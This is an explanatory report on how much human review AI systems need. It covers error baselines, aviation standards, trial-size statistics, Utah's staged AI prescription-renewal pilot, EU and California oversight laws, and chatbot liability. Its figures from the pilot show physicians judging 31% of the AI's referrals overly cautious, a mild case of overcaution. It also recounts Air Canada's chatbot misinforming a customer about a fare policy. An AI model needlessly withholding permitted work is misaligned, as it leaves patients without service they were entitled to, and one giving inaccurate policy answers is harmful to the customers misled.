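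The rule also ignores how errors are related. A doctor who misremembers a drug interaction endangers only their own patients, but a model can repeat the same mistake for all the patients whose prescriptions it handles. If the fault affects one prescription in 1,000 and the model handles a million, 1,000 patients get a bad prescription, perhaps before anyone notices. But once someone notices, the developer can correct the fault for everyone at once. For faults of this kind, carefully examining a sample of outputs early on may be more useful than skimming all of them.

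Errors often harm people other than those who decide whether to review. If a company would have to pay only $500 of a $50,000 loss, it would spend at most $3.50 on review, even though the whole loss would justify spending $350. Patients and job applicants usually cannot correct this, because they rarely know how carefully anyone checks the system. A government can require review or make the company pay for more of the harm.

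### Matching the people who do the work now

Emanuel and others who compare AI with doctors suggest that a model should do at least as well as the people it would replace. Applying that standard requires knowing those people's error rate, which Emanuel admits is uncertain for diagnosis.

In *The prevalence and nature of prescribing and monitoring errors in English general practice* (2013), Avery and colleagues examined the records behind 6,048 prescription items and found an error in about one item in 20 and a severe error in one in 550. In *National observational study of prescription dispensing accuracy and safety in 50 pharmacies* (2003), Flynn, Barker and Carnahan checked 4,481 prescriptions at American pharmacies and found 77 dispensing errors (1.7%), five of which were clinically important.

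The English study's two error rates differ by a factor of 27, depending on what counts as an error. A company could make its model look much safer than doctors by counting only severe errors for the model but all errors for the doctors.

The cases and the information available also have to be comparable. An AI that passes difficult cases to a doctor should make fewer errors on the rest, because those are easier. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether an AI that renews prescriptions should have access to patients' existing medical records. It compares the AI with American clinicians renewing prescriptions under routine conditions, rather than with an ideal doctor who has the full record and plenty of time. That comparison is fair for deciding whether the AI would make things worse, but it could also perpetuate habits that are already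 unsafe.

### The standard for aircraft

Aviation regulators are much stricter about failures that could destroy a large passenger aircraft. American and European regulators expect each such failure to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and they do not allow any single fault to cause one.

European guidance explains where the number came from:

1. Older aircraft had a serious accident about once in a million flight hours.
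2. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one in 10 million hours.
3. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives one in a billion hours for each.

Regulators based the aviation standard on the existing safety record because they wanted new aircraft to be no less safe than old ones. They also allow a failure to happen far more often if it only adds to the crew's workload than if it causes a crash. An organisation could set limits for an AI agent in the same way, accepting a misfiled invoice once in 1,000 tasks but a deleted database only once in many millions.

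Engineers reach one in a billion by combining independent parts, rather than by flying until something breaks. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation would be wrong for two LLMs that share many of their errors. For ordinary aircraft software, regulators require stricter development and testing the worse a failure would be, rather than assigning a failure probability. Developers also have to trace the code back to written requirements, which nobody can do for the billions of numbers inside an LLM.

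### How many trials it takes

A trial without failures supports a claim about rare errors only if it is large enough. Suppose a system fails at a rate r, independently each time. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, testers need so many trials that a system with rate r would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

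(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/r

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

Three billion hours is about 342 years of non-stop flying for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft. Even a claim of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 if there is one failure. If graders notice only 70% of failures, it takes about 4,300 trials in which they find none. Estimates of 99% time horizons also differ so much because there is little data at high success rates.

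The trials must also resemble the real work, and the system must not change while they run. An office that handles 20 cases a day would need five months to collect 3,000, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Rapid improvement therefore leaves less time to show that a new model can be used with less review.

### Utah's staged withdrawal of review

Utah is testing a compromise in which physicians review everything at first and less as evidence accumulates. A 2024 state law lets officials temporarily waive rules for companies that test AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the health technology company Doctronic to use AI for 12 months to renew prescriptions, and the state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules if the company keeps to the terms. Federal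 law does not allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new one, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The original list of about 190 drugs included antidepressants, blood thinners and a treatment for irregular heartbeat. A renewal has four steps:

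1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle.
2. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network, and passes the case to a physician if it finds one.
3. The AI asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. If the case fits medical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal. Otherwise a physician decides. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

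The agreement reduces review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety in each phase before the next begins, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). But the agreement lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, without setting a pass mark for any of them. Officials must judge what is good enough after seeing the results.

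The phases may also be too small to show that the AI makes severe errors less often than the English doctors did, at one in 550 items. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 1,650 renewals without a failure. If each patient renewed one prescription, a perfect record with 250 patients would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 83. With all 1,250 patients, the limit would be about 1 in 417. The sample would be larger if many patients renewed several drugs, or if Doctronic reviewed 250 prescriptions in each drug class, as Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported.

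Phase 3 could miss a new fault for some time. If the fault affected ten renewals in a month, a random 5% sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about 65%.

### What the pilot has found

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations. For the rest, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

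A second physician then reviewed the recommendations that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two accepted 97% of all recommendations. This figure favors the AI, because reviewing only the questioned cases again could raise the acceptance rate but not lower it. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would have approved about 720. The first physician would have questioned about 65 of those, and the second would not have accepted about 22 of the 65 either.

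Those 22 are not necessarily dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's early update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that Doctronic rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a problem the AI never asked about. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

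According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Agreement between reviewers is a sensible human baseline for a task on which doctors differ, although two doctors who agree can both be wrong.

The same early update reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet, and said outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately. A physician had to authorise every renewal in that period, so the lack of serious incidents is evidence about the AI and a physician together, not about the AI alone. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a research paper from March 2026, predicted that the pilot would move swiftly to large-scale autonomous use, but seven months after its launch the pilot was still in phase 1.

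### The dispute over who should decide

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a fresh judgment about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also denied that renewals are low-risk administrative work.

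The state refused, mainly because a physician was reviewing every renewal. This reason answers the objection to phase 1 but not to the later phases, which are the purpose of the pilot. Officials also noted that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state can cancel the pilot at any time.

TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, is concerned that once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it substantially without the same scrutiny. This raises the trial-size problem again, because evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one.

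In response to some of the criticism, Utah formed a working group with the licensing board, tightened the requirements on medical records and dropped two drugs from the list. In October 2026, it approved three more pilots. The most ambitious, from Nolla Health, lets AI write new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians will review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. These phases are shorter than Doctronic's, which fits the rule that standards should be stricter where errors do more harm, because the most likely side effects of the acne treatments are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla also met the board before the launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee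 the reviews.

### Laws that require a person

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine, but sets no error rate below which oversight becomes unnecessary. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their outputs, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. However, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border authorities.

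Under a 2026 amendment, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. EU data protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by a machine.

How regulators will test compliance is uncertain. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods that range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but finding out whether people press it in time takes an experiment, for example one with planted errors.

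California has chosen a narrower rule. From 1 July 2027, an employer that relies primarily on an automated system to fire or discipline someone must have a person corroborate the decision, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The reviewer can use the information behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel records and witness interviews. The employer may not use output that the reviewer cannot corroborate. The reviewer must therefore do more than sign off, but the rule does not cover hiring or promotion, which a bill vetoed in 2025 would have included.

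Another new California law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. California and Utah have therefore reached opposite decisions on similar technology in the same year. Neither decision follows from an error rate alone, since California's rule would apply even to a system that outperformed doctors.

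### Who pays for an error

A government can also let companies choose what oversight to use and hold them responsible for the results. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal heard the case of Jake Moffatt, who had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

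Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there. It found that the company had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but it is a clear example of a company being held liable for its model's mistake.

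Responsibility is harder to assign when a professional's name is on the decision. Patients keep the right to seek compensation from Doctronic under its agreement, and the company has bought malpractice insurance for its AI, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. But the state also agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. Mello thought the contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, and the state has since had the terms clarified.

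Liability gives companies a reason to review a chatbot's answers only to the extent that people discover errors and claim compensation. If a chatbot gave 1% of customers an answer that cost them C$650, and a reviewer would catch 70% of those answers, review would be worth up to C$4.55 per conversation to a company that had to compensate every affected customer. If only one in 100 of those affected claimed, review would be worth less than five cents per conversation.
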